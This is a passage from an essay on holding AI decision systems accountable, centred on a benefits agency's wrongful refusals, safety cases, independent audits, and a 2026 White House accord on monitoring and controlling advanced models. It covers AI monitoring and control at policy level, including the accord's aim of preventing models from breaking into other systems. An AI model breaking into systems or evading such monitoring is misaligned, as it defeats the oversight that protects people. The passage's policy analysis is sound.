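The benefits agency might state in its safety case that it sends out fewer than ten wrongful refusals a day. It could support this with test results showing that 5% of the system's 350 daily refusals are wrong, and a planted-error test in which caseworkers caught half the errors. About 17.5 refusals a day would be wrong, and fewer than nine would get past the caseworkers. If the agency later gave the caseworkers more claims and they caught only 14% of the errors, about 15 wrongful refusals would go out each day. The statement would be false, even though neither the model nor the safety case had changed. The agency would therefore have to review the safety case whenever the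 workload, the model or the claims changed significantly.

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe. An AI supplier that writes a safety case for a product it wants to sell has the same temptation to assume the product is safe. The agency should have someone other than the supplier try to refute the safety case before relying on it.

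### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Evaluators who work inside AI companies can test some of these arguments, as METR did with the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. They can find problems that are hard to see from outside, but they need the company's permission to do the work and often to publish what they find.

A law can make audits mandatory, as Illinois has done for AI developers. California has instead opted for a registry of auditors. Requiring audits does little if the auditors aren't competent or independent, and a registry has little effect if companies don't have to hire from it. Both states risk repeating the problems of New York City's rule on hiring software, where employers decided for themselves whether the rule applied to them and the city rarely looked for violations.

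The American federal government has relied on a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is a single page and voluntary. It sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
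- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer matters most for accountability, because directors can question managers and make them fix problems. But the layers don't include a public body that could demand the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both keep their promise with audits of very different quality. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the administration has set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about February 2027.

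The accord covers companies that develop advanced models, so it would do little to help a refused claimant. If the benefits supplier built its system on one of those models, the developer's auditor might check whether the model could break into other systems, but would have no reason to check how the agency handles photographed payslips.

### Paperwork without consequences

All these remedies produce more documents, and critics can reasonably doubt that documents change anything. Services Australia was legally required to assess possible data breaches within 30 days, but between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time, according to IDM. It also hadn't fully carried out the data-matching recommendations made after the Robodebt scandal. Hardly anyone outside the agency could use its privacy assessments, because only one of 18 freedom-of-information requests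 for them succeeded.

Paperwork can also do harm. It takes time from caseworkers who already have too little, and an impressive file may wrongly persuade a tribunal that somebody was in control. Manheim and Homewood add that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditors can identify what happened. A second reviewer may catch what the first missed through carelessness, but more reviews don't help if no reviewer understands the system.

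But a forum can't impose consequences unless it can establish what someone did. The national auditors could calculate the 27% figure only because records showed when Services Australia had handled each breach. Australia's parliament could see the nine-day delay within the government because officials' emails and texts survived. People may also act differently when they expect questions, even if nobody is ever punished, as shown by the minister's representative who expected to "get asked" about the AI Safety Institute.

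This reply justifies records that someone will use, but not every form a regulator might invent. For each record, the benefits agency could ask who will read it and what that reader can do if it shows a problem. A monthly compliance report that no one outside the agency sees would fail this test, and the agency could drop it to give caseworkers more time. A dated note of who knew about a faulty update would pass, because a tribunal could use it to order the agency to pay, and the audit office could use it to tell parliament who had let the refusals continue.
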